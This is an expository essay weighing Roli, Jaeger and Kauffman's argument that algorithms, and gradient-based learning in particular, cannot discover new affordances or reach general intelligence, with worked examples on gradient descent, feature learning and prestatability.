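# Whether gradient-based learning can discover affordances and reach open-ended general competence

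## Affordances, gradient-based learning and what is in dispute

An affordance is something, helpful or harmful, that an object or situation lets a particular agent do. Engineers design an engine block to propel a car, but someone without a hammer can crack a coconut on one of its corners. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) use the engine block as a main example in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, noting that it can also serve as a tractor chassis or a paperweight and that its cylinder bores can hold bottles of wine. They argue that nobody can list such uses in advance or deduce one from another, and that algorithms therefore cannot discover new ones or reach general intelligence.

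Most AI systems in wide use today learn by gradient descent, which changes a program's numerical settings in small steps that should each slightly improve a score. Roli and colleagues make a claim about algorithms of every kind, but they also object to gradients in particular. They argue that a robot trying to open a coconut would have no gradient to follow, because nothing would mark its early steps as progress. One can accept this objection and still reject the broader claim.

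### What an affordance is

The American psychologist James Gibson coined the noun "affordance". In *The Senses Considered as Perceptual Systems* (1966), he offered it as a substitute for "values", a word with too much philosophical history, and used it to mean "simply what things furnish, for good or ill". *The Theory of Affordances* (1979) develops the idea with the example of a floor. A surface will support an animal if it is nearly horizontal, nearly flat, large enough and rigid enough. A physicist can measure size and rigidity in standard units, but how much is enough depends on the animal. The surface of a pond supports a water bug but not a horse. An affordance is therefore a relation between an agent and its surroundings, unlike the mass of a stone, which is a property of the stone alone.

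The psychologist William Warren measured one such relation in 1984. *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology* (Lobo, Heras-Escribano and Travieso, 2018) describes how he showed steps of various heights to a group of short people and a group of tall people and asked which steps they could climb. The tall group accepted higher steps, but the difference between the groups disappeared when Warren divided the height at which people's answers changed from yes to no by their leg length. People judged a step climbable when it was lower than about 0.88 of their leg length. By that rule, a 75-centimetre step looks climbable to someone with 100-centimetre legs but not to someone with 80-centimetre legs.

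Gibson held that affordances do not come and go with an agent's needs. A postbox affords posting letters even to a person who has none to post. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of an apple, which affords eating to most humans, hungry or not, but not to cats. For Roli and colleagues, an agent's goals, repertoire of actions and affordances keep producing one another, so new affordances come into existence as the agent changes. This difference affects what it means to discover an affordance. If the engine block already afforded coconut-cracking before anyone tried it, a learner that finds this use by chance has learned something about metal, nuts and its own arms. If the affordance came into being only along with the goal, no earlier list of affordances could have included it, and it is less clear what a search would be looking for.

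Costall (2012), in *Canonical affordances in context*, distinguishes the conventional uses of human artifacts from affordances in general. A chair is for sitting on, even while someone stands on it to change a light bulb, and newcomers usually have to find out an object's intended function rather than invent one. Using the coconut on the engine block is unconventional in the same way as standing on the chair. A program that associates chairs with sitting has learned a convention rather than discovered a use, and nobody in this dispute doubts that programs can do that. Costall adds that people can do many things with an object but not just anything; they cannot, for example, fly on a sheet of paper. An agent that tries out a use can therefore fail, and it can learn from the failure.

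Roli and colleagues call the uses of an object indefinite, meaning that no one can state them beforehand, though they are not necessarily infinite in number. Being "unprestatable" in this sense is stronger than being hard to predict. Anyone can write down the six possible results of a die throw, even though nobody can predict which will occur. Roli and colleagues make the same point about chess programs, whose moves often surprise people although they follow from the rules of the game and the program's calculations.

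### How gradient descent works

A neural network computes its output from its input with the help of a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. To train it, a programmer picks a function *f* that measures how badly the network is doing, so that lower is better. Gradient descent then repeats one operation:

*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − η∇*f*(*w*ₜ)

Here *w*ₜ stands for the parameters after *t* steps, and the gradient ∇*f*(*w*ₜ) gives the slope of *f* at that point in every direction. The minus sign makes the step go downhill, and the learning rate η scales the step. The slope is reliable only near *w*ₜ, so lecture notes from the University of British Columbia advise using it locally and rechecking it regularly.

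With a single parameter, the whole procedure can be shown on a graph. *Landscapes and Gradient Descent*, part of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, uses the function *f*(*x*) = *x* cos(0.15π*x*). Between *x* = −7 and *x* = 10, its graph has a shallow valley with its floor near *x* = −1.83, where *f* is about −1.2, and a deep valley with its floor near *x* = 7.27, where *f* is about −7.0. Between the valleys is a hill with its top near *x* = 1.83.

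The first run starts at *x* = 0 with η = 0.5. The slope there is 1, so the first step leads to 0 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.5. The slope at −0.5 is about 0.92, so the second step leads to −0.5 − 0.5 × 0.92 = −0.96. The value of *f* falls from 0 to −0.49 and then to −0.86, and further steps end at the bottom of the shallow valley. The second run uses the same rule but starts at *x* = 10, where *f* is also 0. The slope there is 4.71, so the first step leads to 7.64. The second leads to 7.29, where *f* is almost −7.0. The first run misses the better solution because the method is local. The slope at 0 contains no information about a valley beyond the hill, and any small move toward that valley would increase *f* at first.

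A large network need not stay in the first valley it reaches. Even in this example, a run from *x* = 10 with η = 2 overshoots the deep valley and settles in the shallow one. Dive into Deep Learning's *Optimization and Deep Learning* adds that networks usually train on small random batches of data, and the resulting noise in the slope can move the parameters out of a poor valley. The number of parameters also matters, because a point where the slope is zero is a valley floor only if the ground curves upward in every direction. If each direction were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others, the chance of that with *d* parameters would be 2⁻ᵈ, which is below one in a thousand for ten parameters. Most zero-slope points at high values of *f* are instead saddles, which curve downward in at least one direction, and gradient descent nearly always leaves them.

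Flat regions can be a worse problem for gradient descent. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of minimising tanh *x* from *x* = 4, where the slope is only about 0.0013. With a learning rate of η = 1, gradient descent needs 370 steps to get from 4 to 2. Where the slope is exactly zero in every direction and there is no noise, it never moves. This case is closer than the two valleys to what Roli and colleagues describe, because nothing their robot does early on changes its score.

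### Learning from text and learning from reward

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. If that probability was 0.1, the penalty is 2.30; at 0.5 it is 0.69. Gradient descent changes the parameters to lower the average penalty over an enormous amount of text. Every word in the text serves as a correct answer, so the learner almost always has a gradient to follow. The model this stage produces is called a base model. Without handling any objects, it can reproduce a great many affordances that people have written about. The open question is whether it can find uses that nobody has described.

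In reinforcement learning, the program is not given correct answers. It acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes so that actions that brought more reward become more likely. *Rediscovering Affordance* (Liao, Todi and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to how people learn to use unfamiliar controls. Someone who has never used a rotary dial may push it first. When nothing happens, they become less likely to push, try another movement, and eventually turn it. Such a learner has to divide its efforts between actions that already work and exploration, which means trying actions for what they may reveal. Its data come from its own actions, so it can learn only from what it tries. If the reward comes only when the coconut opens, and no attempt opens it, every attempt earns zero and the program has no basis for favoring one over another.

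"Step" has two meanings here. Gradient descent takes small steps among parameter values, while a robot that lifts a coconut, carries it to the engine block and brings it down on a corner takes steps in the world, the first two of which may earn no reward. Even when its parameters change only slightly, the robot can do something quite different from before, because most such learning programs choose their actions partly at random. Roli and colleagues are referring to steps in the world when they write that there is "no landscape to search by exploiting its gradients". Even if there is no gradient there, the parameters may still have one, depending on how the program explores and what it has learned before.

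### Open-endedness and general competence

A system is open-ended if it keeps producing things that are both new to an observer and learnable by that observer. Biological evolution is the standard example. A generator of random noise is not open-ended because, although its output is always new, the observer can learn nothing from it.

General competence is the ability to do well on a wide range of tasks, including kinds not met in training. Roli and colleagues use a different standard for general intelligence, a list of traits that includes setting one's own goals, dealing with ill-defined situations and creating new representations of knowledge. A program that did well on almost any task people gave it, but never chose a goal for itself, would be generally competent and still fall short of their standard. They seem to allow for this when they grant that algorithms may achieve "quite impressive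 and general abilities". An argument against machine general intelligence in their sense is therefore not automatically an argument against general competence.

### Three claims

The claim that machines cannot discover affordances has three versions. The strong version, which Roli and colleagues defend for both robots and programs without bodies, is that no algorithm can find genuinely new affordances. The middle version is that no method that improves a fixed score by local steps can find them, though other algorithms might. The weak version is that present gradient-based methods find them too rarely, too slowly or too narrowly to reach general competence. The strong version implies the middle one, because gradient descent is an algorithm, but refuting the strong version would not refute the middle one. For example, a program that blindly tried every movement of a robot arm until a coconut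 cracked might count as evidence against the strong version, but it would not be evidence about gradient-based learning.

A proof could establish the strong claim if "new affordance" were defined exactly enough to reason about, and a single clear counterexample would refute it. Most of the difficulty is in agreeing on what counts as a clear counterexample. Suppose a robot cracks the nut because its programmers gave it a rule about sharp corners and breakable things. Roli and colleagues reply, reasonably, that it has found nothing new. But they say much the same about a deep network that detects unforeseen correlations in data, because people chose the variables and the score. If every success by a program is taken to show that the solution was implicit in its design, no experiment can count against the claim. A test is useful only if both sides agree beforehand on what would count as new,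 and to whom, because "new to the program" is a much easier standard to meet than "new to everybody".

Theorems also bear on the middle claim. A mathematician can prove that for some class of problems the gradient carries almost no information about the solution, and an experimenter can build a task with a deceptive objective, a score whose local improvement leads away from the goal. Both results hold only for the problems they cover, so the general conclusion also requires showing that finding real affordances is a problem of that sort. One genuinely new affordance found by a gradient-trained system would refute the claim in its universal form, provided the gradient-trained part found it. This condition matters because many systems combine a trained network with random sampling, explicit search and a separate program that checks candidate answers.

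The weak claim is about rates, so no theorem or single success can settle it. The relevant measurements include how often a system finds an unfamiliar use, how many attempts it needs, and how far its performance drops when the surroundings differ from those of training. The claim also needs a threshold, because "too rarely" means little unless someone specifies how often is enough. These measurements go out of date quickly. When Roli and colleagues published their argument in January 2022, they named GPT-3 as the latest text-generating system, and several generations of models have since replaced it. Its failures are still evidence about GPT-3, but anyone who defends the weak claim now has to measure the systems of 2026.

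## The argument that algorithms cannot find new affordances

Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist, and Andrea Roli, a computer scientist, had already used the engine block and the coconut to make a point about evolution. In *Emergence of Organisms* (2020), they argued that because nobody can deduce one use of an object from another, there can be no deductive theory of how living things evolve. Two years later, Roli and colleagues turned the example against artificial intelligence. Their argument has this structure:

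1. The uses of an object are indefinite in number and have no order, so nobody can list them in advance.
2. Nobody can deduce one use of an object from another.
3. An algorithm works by deduction from a predefined ontology, which is the stock of objects, properties and relations that a program can represent.
4. Therefore an algorithm cannot find a use that its ontology does not already contain or imply.
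5. General intelligence requires finding and exploiting new uses.
6. Therefore no algorithm can reach general intelligence.

Roli and colleagues also argue that algorithms cannot want anything, so they have no goals for which an object could be useful. Their objection about gradients, which appears later in a passage on robots, depends on a separate premise.

### Why nobody can list the uses of an object

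Suppose someone plugs a leaking ceiling by wrapping a cork in a wax-soaked rag, stuffing it into the hole and holding it there with duct tape. Roli and colleagues call this jury-rigging. It usually takes several objects and several steps, mostly without a plan, and it relies on only a few of each object's properties. In this repair, the wax matters because it keeps water out, and its flammability is irrelevant.

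A screwdriver can open a can of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. In *The World Is Not a Theorem*, Kauffman and Roli (2021) add that its owner can tie it to a stick to spear fish, then rent out the spear for 5% of the catch. They also point out that nobody in 1265 could have used a screwdriver to short an electrical connection. No amount of study would have let a person in 1265 list all the tool's uses, because some depended on things that did not yet exist.

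Even the parts of an object depend on what someone wants from it. Someone who uses a car for transport divides it into an engine, wheels and so on, while someone who wants to fry eggs on the hot engine block would divide it differently and might ignore the wheels. Roli and colleagues conclude that no single way of dividing a thing into parts serves every purpose.

All this is plausible, but it does not yet show that algorithms are limited. A spam filter can sort e-mails written after its programmer finished it, even though nobody could have listed them all in advance. The filter needs only a way to represent any message, such as a string of characters. A program that looks for uses would likewise need a way to represent them, so the argument depends mainly on what Roli and colleagues claim about deduction and ontologies.

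### In what sense algorithms are deductive

Roli and colleagues define an algorithm as any process that can run on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any step-by-step computation. Their example is a planning program, which starts with a description of a situation, a goal, and a set of actions with their requirements and effects, then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Telling such a program that an engine block makes a good paperweight does not help it open a coconut. It could find the solution if its programmers specified that the block has rigid, sharp corners, that hitting breakable objects against such corners breaks them, and that coconuts are breakable.

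The planner in this example works out the new use from facts about materials, not from an earlier use. The premise that nobody can deduce one use from another therefore rules out only one way of finding a new use. The conclusion follows only if the program also cannot derive the use from anything else it can represent or learn. A good enough physics simulator could simulate hitting a coconut against the corner of an engine block without containing any rule about breakable things. Roli and colleagues could answer that the use was implicit in the simulator's equations. But by that standard, every use of an engine block is implicit in the laws of physics, so a person who cracks a nut on one has not found anything new either.

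Kauffman and Roli also consider the objection that a sufficiently detailed description of the universe would cover all affordances. They reply that biology explains parts by what they do for the whole organism. For example, hearts exist because pumping blood kept organisms alive. That may be why hearts exist, but it gives no reason to think that a simulated coconut would fail to crack.

The word "deductive" causes another difficulty. Roli and colleagues cite the logician Saul Kripke, who treated computation as a special form of mathematical deduction, with the instructions and the input as premises. A program that records the temperature every hour is deductive in this sense, even though it records facts its programmer never knew. Kripke's view supports the claim that each step of a computation follows from the program and its data, but Roli and colleagues need the much stronger claim that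 everything a program concludes follows from what its designers put in. They defend it by saying that people choose the variables in which the data arrive. The argument then depends on whether a program can form new concepts out of old variables.

They extend the point beyond deduction. Someone who sees many black ravens and infers that all ravens are black already has the concepts "raven" and "black". They argue that a program that updates probabilities to improve engine blocks as paperweights will never learn from those updates that the blocks can crack coconuts. That seems right for a program that only measures how well blocks hold down paper, but the argument applies less to one that also records what happens when things fall on the blocks.

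Roli and colleagues' example of Lego bricks involves two problems: representing a new shape and recognising a use for it. Bricks fit together only in fixed ways, so although the number of possible constructions is huge, the kinds of parts and connections are known from the start. Adhesive tape can join bricks in ways that their studs do not allow, and a cutter can make pieces of any shape. A program with a fixed catalogue of bricks could not represent these pieces. A program that stores shapes as coordinates could represent any cut as precisely as its memory allows, including cuts its programmer never imagined. But it could not recognise from the coordinates alone that one of the pieces would make a good hinge. Roli and colleagues do say that which combinations are meaningful depends on one's circumstances, and the example supports their argument better on recognising uses than on representing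 shapes.

There is also a logical gap. Roli and colleagues compare their result to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and grant that one can always extend a formal model to include a behavior it missed, although the process never ends. If *M* stands for a formal model and *u* for a use, they are saying:

for every *M*, there is some *u* that *M* leaves out.

Even if no program can list every use of an object, it does not follow that some use is beyond every program, or that a program can never find a use outside its starting model. People find new uses for a screwdriver without knowing them all, and a program that kept revising its model could do the same.

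### Does the lack of a list mean the lack of a set?

In *The World Is Not a Theorem*, Kauffman and Roli use the same observations to argue more broadly that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, does not apply to the emergence of new affordances, and that numbers, equations and probabilities therefore do not either. They support this by examining several of the theory's basic principles.

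Under the axiom of extensionality, two sets are identical if and only if they have the same members. Kauffman and Roli object that nobody can prove whether the uses of a screwdriver are the same as those of an engine block. But the axiom only defines when two sets are identical, and does not require that anyone be able to check. Mathematicians often work with sets that nobody can list. For example, Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, so no algorithm can list all and only the programs that run forever. Those programs still form a set, because every program either stops or does not.

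Their argument about zero is weaker. One definition of zero is based on sets that have no members. Kauffman and Roli translate this into "the set of all objects that have exactly 0 uses" and say that we cannot obtain such a set. But if every object has some use, the set of objects with no uses is the empty set they say is missing.

They also argue that the counting numbers require a successor relation, in which each number has a next one, while uses have no order. But things can be counted without having an order of their own. Seven coins in a pocket are seven in any arrangement. The axiom of choice also implies that every set can be well-ordered, meaning arranged so that every non-empty subset has a first member. The order need not be natural or informative. For example, one could order the known uses of a screwdriver by the date someone first recorded them, and alphabetically where the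 dates are the same.

Kauffman and Roli have a better argument when they compare uses with real numbers, which also cannot all appear on one list. Every real number, they say, is a string of symbols from a finite alphabet that people already know, whereas future uses do not exist yet and have no names. If the future is truly open, there may be no fact today about which uses people will have found by the year 3000, and so no set of them today. Even so, for each date there is a set of the uses found up to then. *The use of knowledge in open-ended systems* (2024) describes Kauffman's own idea of an expanding range of possibilities in this way. Leaving out a subscript for the individual observer, it calls a system open-ended if

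𝒫ₜ₊₁ ∖ 𝒫ₜ ≠ ∅,

which means that something is possible at time *t* + 1 that was not possible at time *t*. The formula uses set theory to describe novelty without predicting what the novelty will be.

It can also be unclear what counts as one use, such as whether wedging a window is the same use as wedging a door. A robot's designer can avoid the question by describing movements instead of uses. Suppose an arm has six joints, each of which accepts one of 256 commands ten times a second. In one minute the arm can receive 256³⁶⁰⁰ different sequences of commands, or roughly 10⁸⁶⁷⁰. This finite set contains every one-minute sequence that would make the arm crack a coconut, even though nobody has listed the ways of doing so. No computer could try every sequence, which is a serious practical problem but doesn't affect whether the set exists.

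Kauffman and Roli have narrowed their claim. In their first version, from January 2021, they ruled out any "mathematical theory of affordances". In the version published that November, they ruled out only a theory based on sets and suggested that "perhaps new kinds of mathematics can be invented". In the published referee reports on *The World Is Not a Theorem*, one referee thought the argument applied only to "syntactic" systems, which manipulate symbols without regard to meaning, and Kauffman and Roli added the word to their text. The other asked whether the obstacle lay in human knowledge or in the world itself. Kauffman and Roli answered that it lay in the world, although they tell an imagined critic in the article that "we are clearly referring to human impossibility". The difference matters for machines because a robot might stumble on a use that no human could have foreseen.

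Kauffman and Roli (2023), in *A third transition in science?*, describe the argument as "not a mathematical proof but a conceptual demonstration". They doubt that a formal proof is possible, because it would have to use set theory to show that set theory cannot be used. Garte, Marshall and Kauffman (2025), in *The Reasonable Ineffectiveness of Mathematics in the Biological Sciences*, again say that set theory fails to capture the creativity of evolution. The 2022 argument does not need this claim about set theory, and a reader can reject it while accepting that nobody can deduce which uses will appear next.

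### The robot and the coconut

A program inside a computer has access only to what people have put there, but a robot can sense and move through the physical world. Roli and colleagues accept that sensing and moving allow a robot to learn. A four-legged robot can develop a fast, stable gait from the forces it senses through its legs, guided by a score such as forward speed. They then describe a task for which they think no such score exists.

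Roli and colleagues imagine a robot that has to open coconuts. Its only tool is an engine block, which it is using as a paperweight, and throwing the nuts against a wall does not break them. They allow that the robot could hit the block while moving at random and discover that it is hard and sharp. This is a considerable concession, because the robot would have learned something about the block that nobody told it. But they object that it has no way of knowing that the discovery matters. Another random movement might push the block to the left, and they ask how the robot could understand that "hard and sharp" will be useful and "move to the left" will not.

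A use may also depend on more than one property. If a coconut lies beside the block, tipping the block over might crack it, but only if the position, weight and direction of the fall are all right. The robot cannot deduce any of these from the others. Kauffman and Roli (2023) describe a longer sequence in *What is consciousness?*. The robot turns the block 40° counterclockwise, tips it to an angle of 24° with the floor, picks up an object that is in fact a coconut, and drives it against a corner hard enough to crack the shell but not to destroy the nut. After the first turn, the coconut is as closed as before. They write that the robot "cannot accumulate successes until it happens upon the final success".

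A hypothetical example shows how much feedback after each action matters. Suppose opening the nut takes eight steps, the robot chooses among ten actions at each step, and only one sequence works. If the robot picks complete sequences at random, it will need 100 million attempts on average, or about 190 years at one minute per attempt. If a signal told it whether each action was right, and it could retry each step until it succeeded, it would need about ten tries per step, or 80 in all. With the same actions available, it would finish in about 80 minutes at one minute per try.

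The estimate of 190 years depends on only one sequence working. But Kauffman and Roli say there are indefinitely many other ways to crack a coconut on the block, which makes the robot's task easier. If 1,000 of the 100 million sequences worked, the average would fall to 100,000 attempts, or about ten weeks. The 40° turn is probably also unnecessary, since a block has corners whichever way it faces.

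Roli and colleagues say that the robot can succeed only by luck or with a preprogrammed ontology that lets it infer several steps ahead. This leaves out what the robot may have learned earlier. A robot that had cracked walnuts on stones might be more likely to strike a coconut against something hard, even though no programmer had told it to. People rely on experience in the same way. A person turns the block before picking up the coconut because they already have some idea of what will happen next, even though turning the block gives them no sign of progress.

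The conclusion also changed between the two papers. In 2022, Roli and colleagues concluded that the robot cannot connect the necessary features. In *What is consciousness?*, Kauffman and Roli conclude that a robot "can rarely find" such a sequence in the time available to it, but still infer that robots cannot reach general intelligence. If robots can find such a sequence even rarely, then finding one is possible, and the later conclusion is only about how often they succeed. This is close to the weak claim that present methods are too slow, and Kauffman and Roli do not estimate the rate.

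### Why the premise about gradients is separate

Roli and colleagues argue that there is no gradient because each step is a search among possibilities that nobody can define in advance. But a problem can have either a gradient or a definable set of possibilities without the other. For example, a four-digit combination lock has exactly 10,000 settings, which anyone can list, but a good lock gives no sign that three of the four digits are correct, so there is no gradient to follow.

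Kauffman's favorite biological example, the swim bladder, counts against this argument. It helps a fish stay at a given depth, and is thought to have evolved from the lungs of early fish after water got into them. Kauffman and Roli say that nobody could have stated this new function in advance. Yet once a partly filled lung helped a fish control its buoyancy even slightly, natural selection could favor small improvements. So there can be a gradient toward a use that nobody could have listed, at least after the first useful version appears.

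The same separation applies to machines. A program limited to the concepts its designers chose might still receive a helpful score, such as one that rises as the coconut gets closer to the corner. It would find the use, although Roli and colleagues would not call it new. Another program might form a new concept of hard, sharp things from its own sensor readings but receive no reward until a nut opened. It could represent the solution, but no signal would lead the program to try it. If the premise about deduction is false, the strong claim about all algorithms loses its main support, but gradient-based learning could still fail for lack of a signal. Gradient-based learning would also still face whatever limit the ontology imposes, even if the premise about gradients is false.

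Even if the robot's actions earn no reward, its network can still get a gradient from another task, such as predicting its next sensor readings.

### Computers that might escape the limit

Roli and colleagues say they are sympathetic to the objection that new kinds of computing could solve the problem. Their impossibility claim covers only "the current algorithmic frame of AI research", by which they mean Turing machines. They suggest that one "obvious way" out is to build robots or computing devices from living cells. They are curious about this but also apprehensive, because a machine that chose its own goals might be impossible for people to control. Jaeger later predicted in *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) that if anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, it will come out of a biological laboratory. In *What is consciousness?*, Kauffman and Roli instead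 argue that the mind is partly quantum and discuss possible "trans-Turing systems".

None of this exempts gradient descent on ordinary computers from their argument, because a larger network, a different architecture or a better training method is still an algorithm in their sense. But the concession does limit the argument to algorithms, so a general intelligence built out of living cells would not refute it.

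### Replies from machine-learning researchers

Machine-learning researchers seem to have published no detailed reply to the argument. The direct responses are brief forum comments. In *Thoughts on paper "How Organisms Come to Know the World"*, a forum user who claimed almost no technical knowledge of AI asked why a program that learns would need a predefined list of uses, since such programs often reach their goals in unexpected ways. One commenter objected to the statement that an algorithm's inputs entirely determine its outputs, with no contribution from its internal history. The commenter noted that a trained language model has gigabytes of parameters shaped by training. This is a fair criticism of that statement, but it does not explain how the robot would open the coconut.

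A similar argument has received a fuller answer. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that machines cannot have general intelligence because nobody can perfectly model the human neurocognitive system. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024) replies that they show only a practical impossibility with current mathematical techniques, and that a perfect model may not be necessary. Both points also apply to Kauffman and Roli's argument, because they leave room for new mathematics and a robot does not have to model every use of an engine block to find one.

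Most of the response is indirect and comes from experiments. *Hierarchical Affordance Discovery using Intrinsic Motivation* (2020) describes a robot that adds to its own list of affordances. After each episode, the robot notes which kinds of outcome its actions produced, picks one kind and checks whether it fits an existing affordance. If adding the new data would make that affordance's predictions worse, the robot can create a new affordance and train a small neural network to predict which objects it applies to. Roli and colleagues could still object that the network takes a given set of object properties as its input.

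When the system in *What Objects Enable, Not What They Are* (2026) doesn't have the affordances it needs for a task, it shows an image of the object to a model trained on pictures and text, prompts it for relevant affordances, and adds them to its memory. The model might output "traversable" for something the robot could drive over. This affordance is new to the robot's memory, but people already know that they can cross things, so the example leaves open whether a machine could find a use unknown to everyone.

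*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) comes closer to the general dispute. It agrees that a model trained on a fixed dataset has limits, but proposes to overcome them by having such models keep recombining concepts while an external measure checks whether the results are valid. Roli and colleagues would call this combinatorial novelty, not real novelty. But the person with the leaking ceiling also combined familiar things (a cork, a rag, some wax and a roll of tape) and learned that the combination worked when the dripping stopped.

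## Whether a learning program is confined to the concepts its designers supplied

Roli and colleagues hold that a program can find only what its predefined ontology contains or implies. "Predefined" could mean several things. A concept may be *listed*, meaning that someone wrote it into the program, for instance as a rule about sharp corners. It may be only *representable*, meaning that some setting of the program's adjustable numbers would make the program respond to it. Or the program may be *rule-bound*, meaning that each of its steps follows from fixed instructions and its data. Every program on an ordinary computer is rule-bound and can represent only a limited range of concepts. The conclusion that a program cannot find new uses requires the much stronger premise that its concepts are listed.

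An image format can represent far more pictures than anyone has listed. A color picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels consists of three million whole numbers between 0 and 255, so the format allows 256³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ pictures, roughly a 1 followed by 7.2 million zeros. These include every photograph that anyone will ever take at that resolution, even of inventions that do not exist yet. But the format does not help anyone find those photographs, because nearly all the pictures it allows look like static.

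A rule-bound program can also acquire items that nobody listed. The compression method LZW starts with a dictionary of single characters. When it reads a string that is not in the dictionary, it adds the string and starts again from the string's last character. From "cococo" it adds "co", then "oc", then "coc". From a Finnish novel it collects common pieces of Finnish words, even if its programmer knew no Finnish.

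Roli and colleagues would also call this combinatorial novelty, but the question in the robot and coconut example is whether the program can find a useful combination and act on it.

If two situations always produce identical sensor readings, no program can learn from those readings to treat them differently. For example, a robot with only a camera cannot tell a steel block from a foam replica that looks exactly the same, but it probably could if it were also able to knock on them.

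### How a network forms features that nobody specified

Suppose a robot strikes nuts against various objects, and its designers record only the force on its hand one millisecond and ten milliseconds after each blow. Against steel the force peaks at once, so the readings are 4 and 1 in arbitrary units, and the nut cracks. Against a cushion the readings are 1 and 4, and the nut stays whole. A single artificial neuron multiplies the two readings by adjustable weights and adds the results. It is trained to output 1 when the nut cracks and 0 when it does not, by minimising half the sum of the squared errors.

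With both weights at 0 and a learning rate of 0.05, the first step of gradient descent changes them to 0.2 and 0.05. The neuron then outputs 0.85 for steel and 0.4 for the cushion. After the second step, the weights are about 0.21 and −0.02, and the outputs are about 0.82 and 0.12. Further steps bring the weights toward about 0.267 and −0.067, where the outputs are 1 and 0. The neuron then responds strongly to early force and slightly negatively to late force, so it is a crude measure of hardness. The program could represent every weighted sum of the two readings from the start, but nobody gave it a variable for hardness.

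Training adjusts billions of weights in a large network, and researchers have to find out afterwards what the network responds to. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) describes a feature as a pattern of activation that people can interpret, such as one that always occurs when the input is a picture of a clown. A feature often does not correspond to a single neuron, because networks encode more features than they have dimensions. For example, two neurons can encode five features if each feature is a direction in the plane of their activations, 72 degrees from the next. Fully activating one feature then also activates its two neighbors at about 0.31 of full strength (cos 72°). This overlap does little harm as long as few features are active at once.

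To separate the features, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to reproduce the activations *x* of one layer by way of a much wider layer. A common score to minimise is

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ|*f*ᵢ|,

where *x̂* is the reconstruction, the *f*ᵢ are the activations of the wide layer, and λ sets the penalty for using many of them at once. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate each *f*ᵢ most and try to name it. The names therefore come after training.

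According to *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026), a single sentence can activate thousands of features in a language model. Many of the most active ones reflect punctuation, formatting or broad patterns of discourse, and related ideas are often spread over several neighboring features. Designers did not write these features down, but that does not show that any of them is new to people. The network in the clown example learned a human concept from pictures that people had made. Researchers also name a feature by recognising it, so this method is probably better at finding familiar concepts than unfamiliar ones.

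### Whether the data and the score fix the ontology anyway

Roli and colleagues anticipated the objection that nobody explicitly predefines a deep network's ontology. They grant this, but say that the algorithm and the training scenario supply the ontology implicitly, through the variables and the score that people choose. They say the same of scores that specify no task, such as one that rewards a robot for coordinated movement, because someone chose those too. They add that removing every bias would not help, because any regularity, even an accidental one, would then be meaningful.

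A learner does need a bias. Three yes-or-no readings have eight combinations, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules that assign an answer to each combination. After a learner has seen the correct answers for seven combinations, two of the rules still fit the data equally well, and they disagree about the eighth. This applies to animals as much as to programs. But a bias, such as a preference for simple rules, is not the same as a list of concepts supplied by the designers.

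The score determines less than the reply suggests. The penalty for predicting the next symbol badly has the same formula for French prose, chess games and DNA sequences, but the features that reduce it depend on the data, and designers often do not know what their data contain. In the nut example, the designers chose the force readings and chose to record whether the nut cracked. Those choices made a hardness neuron useful, but the designers did not need to know that hardness mattered. "Implicitly given" here means that the program could represent the concept and the data favored it. A person who learns about engine blocks by handling them also depends on facts from outside.

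The reply is more convincing about goals. If the designers had scored the robot on stacking objects, the same neuron might never have learned to measure hardness, and the robot could not have decided for itself that food was worth having. That counts against the robot having general intelligence as Roli and colleagues define it, but it matters less for general competence.

### Unpredictable and unprestatable

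Roli and colleagues point out that some programs must be run to the end before anyone can know their output, but are still algorithms. In July 2026, Roli, Succi and Kauffman, in *Artificial intelligence*, applied the distinction between unpredictable and unprestatable to current AI systems, including language models. They accept that there are theoretical and practical limits on predicting what these systems produce. But they maintain that the systems are not unprestatable, because true novelty requires a process whose space of possibilities changes in ways nobody can predict. Their examples of such novelty are the evolution of the biosphere and some human art.

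Kauffman, in *Emergence Is Not Engineering*, an interview with *Noema*, sees great promise in AI for monitoring ecosystems and finding good trade-offs among goals that people have already stated. But he says that AI "cannot invent or predict new phase spaces". A phase space is the set of all states a system could be in, described by a chosen set of variables. He adds that nobody knows the full set of evolution's possible outcomes (its sample space), so nobody can assign probabilities to them.

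Language models complicate this because a model that gives every possible next word a probability above zero also gives some probability to every sentence, including one that describes a use people will discover in 2100. So the sample space of sentences is known even if the sample space of uses is not. But this only means that the model can represent the new use. The probability may be too small to matter, and the model may not classify the idea as a good one.

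*On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) similarly distinguishes predicting which abilities a particular model will develop from stating the full set of abilities such models could develop. A person could fail to do the first and still be able to do the second. A language model's overall prediction error falls predictably as its size, data and computing power increase, but this trend is not enough to do either.

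*Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (Palessandro, 2026) defines the terms precisely enough to prove theorems. A description of a system sorts its complete states into classes and ignores differences within each class, as "hard" and "soft" sort objects into two groups. There are 15 ways to sort four states and 115,975 ways to sort ten. A finite system has finitely many descriptions, so one could in principle list them all. If the system is also deterministic, it eventually repeats itself, so one could run it until then and see which descriptions become relevant. No finite deterministic system with fully specified rules is therefore strictly unprestatable, because its relevant descriptions could in principle be listed in advance, although the list may be too long for anyone to write.

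Infinite systems can behave differently. Palessandro describes a model that amounts to an endless row of switches, numbered from 0. Switch 0 is a display, and the others never change. At each moment, a mechanism either copies one of the other switches to the display or sets the display to zero. To predict the display, an observer must know the settings of the switches the mechanism will copy. If it copies switches 1, 2, 3 and so on in order, an observer can tell in advance that every switch will eventually matter.

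In another version, the mechanism alternates among all possible programs, running each a step at a time with its own number as input. When program *n* stops, the mechanism copies switch *n*. Switch *n* therefore becomes relevant if and only if program *n* stops on input *n*, and no algorithm can decide this for every *n*.

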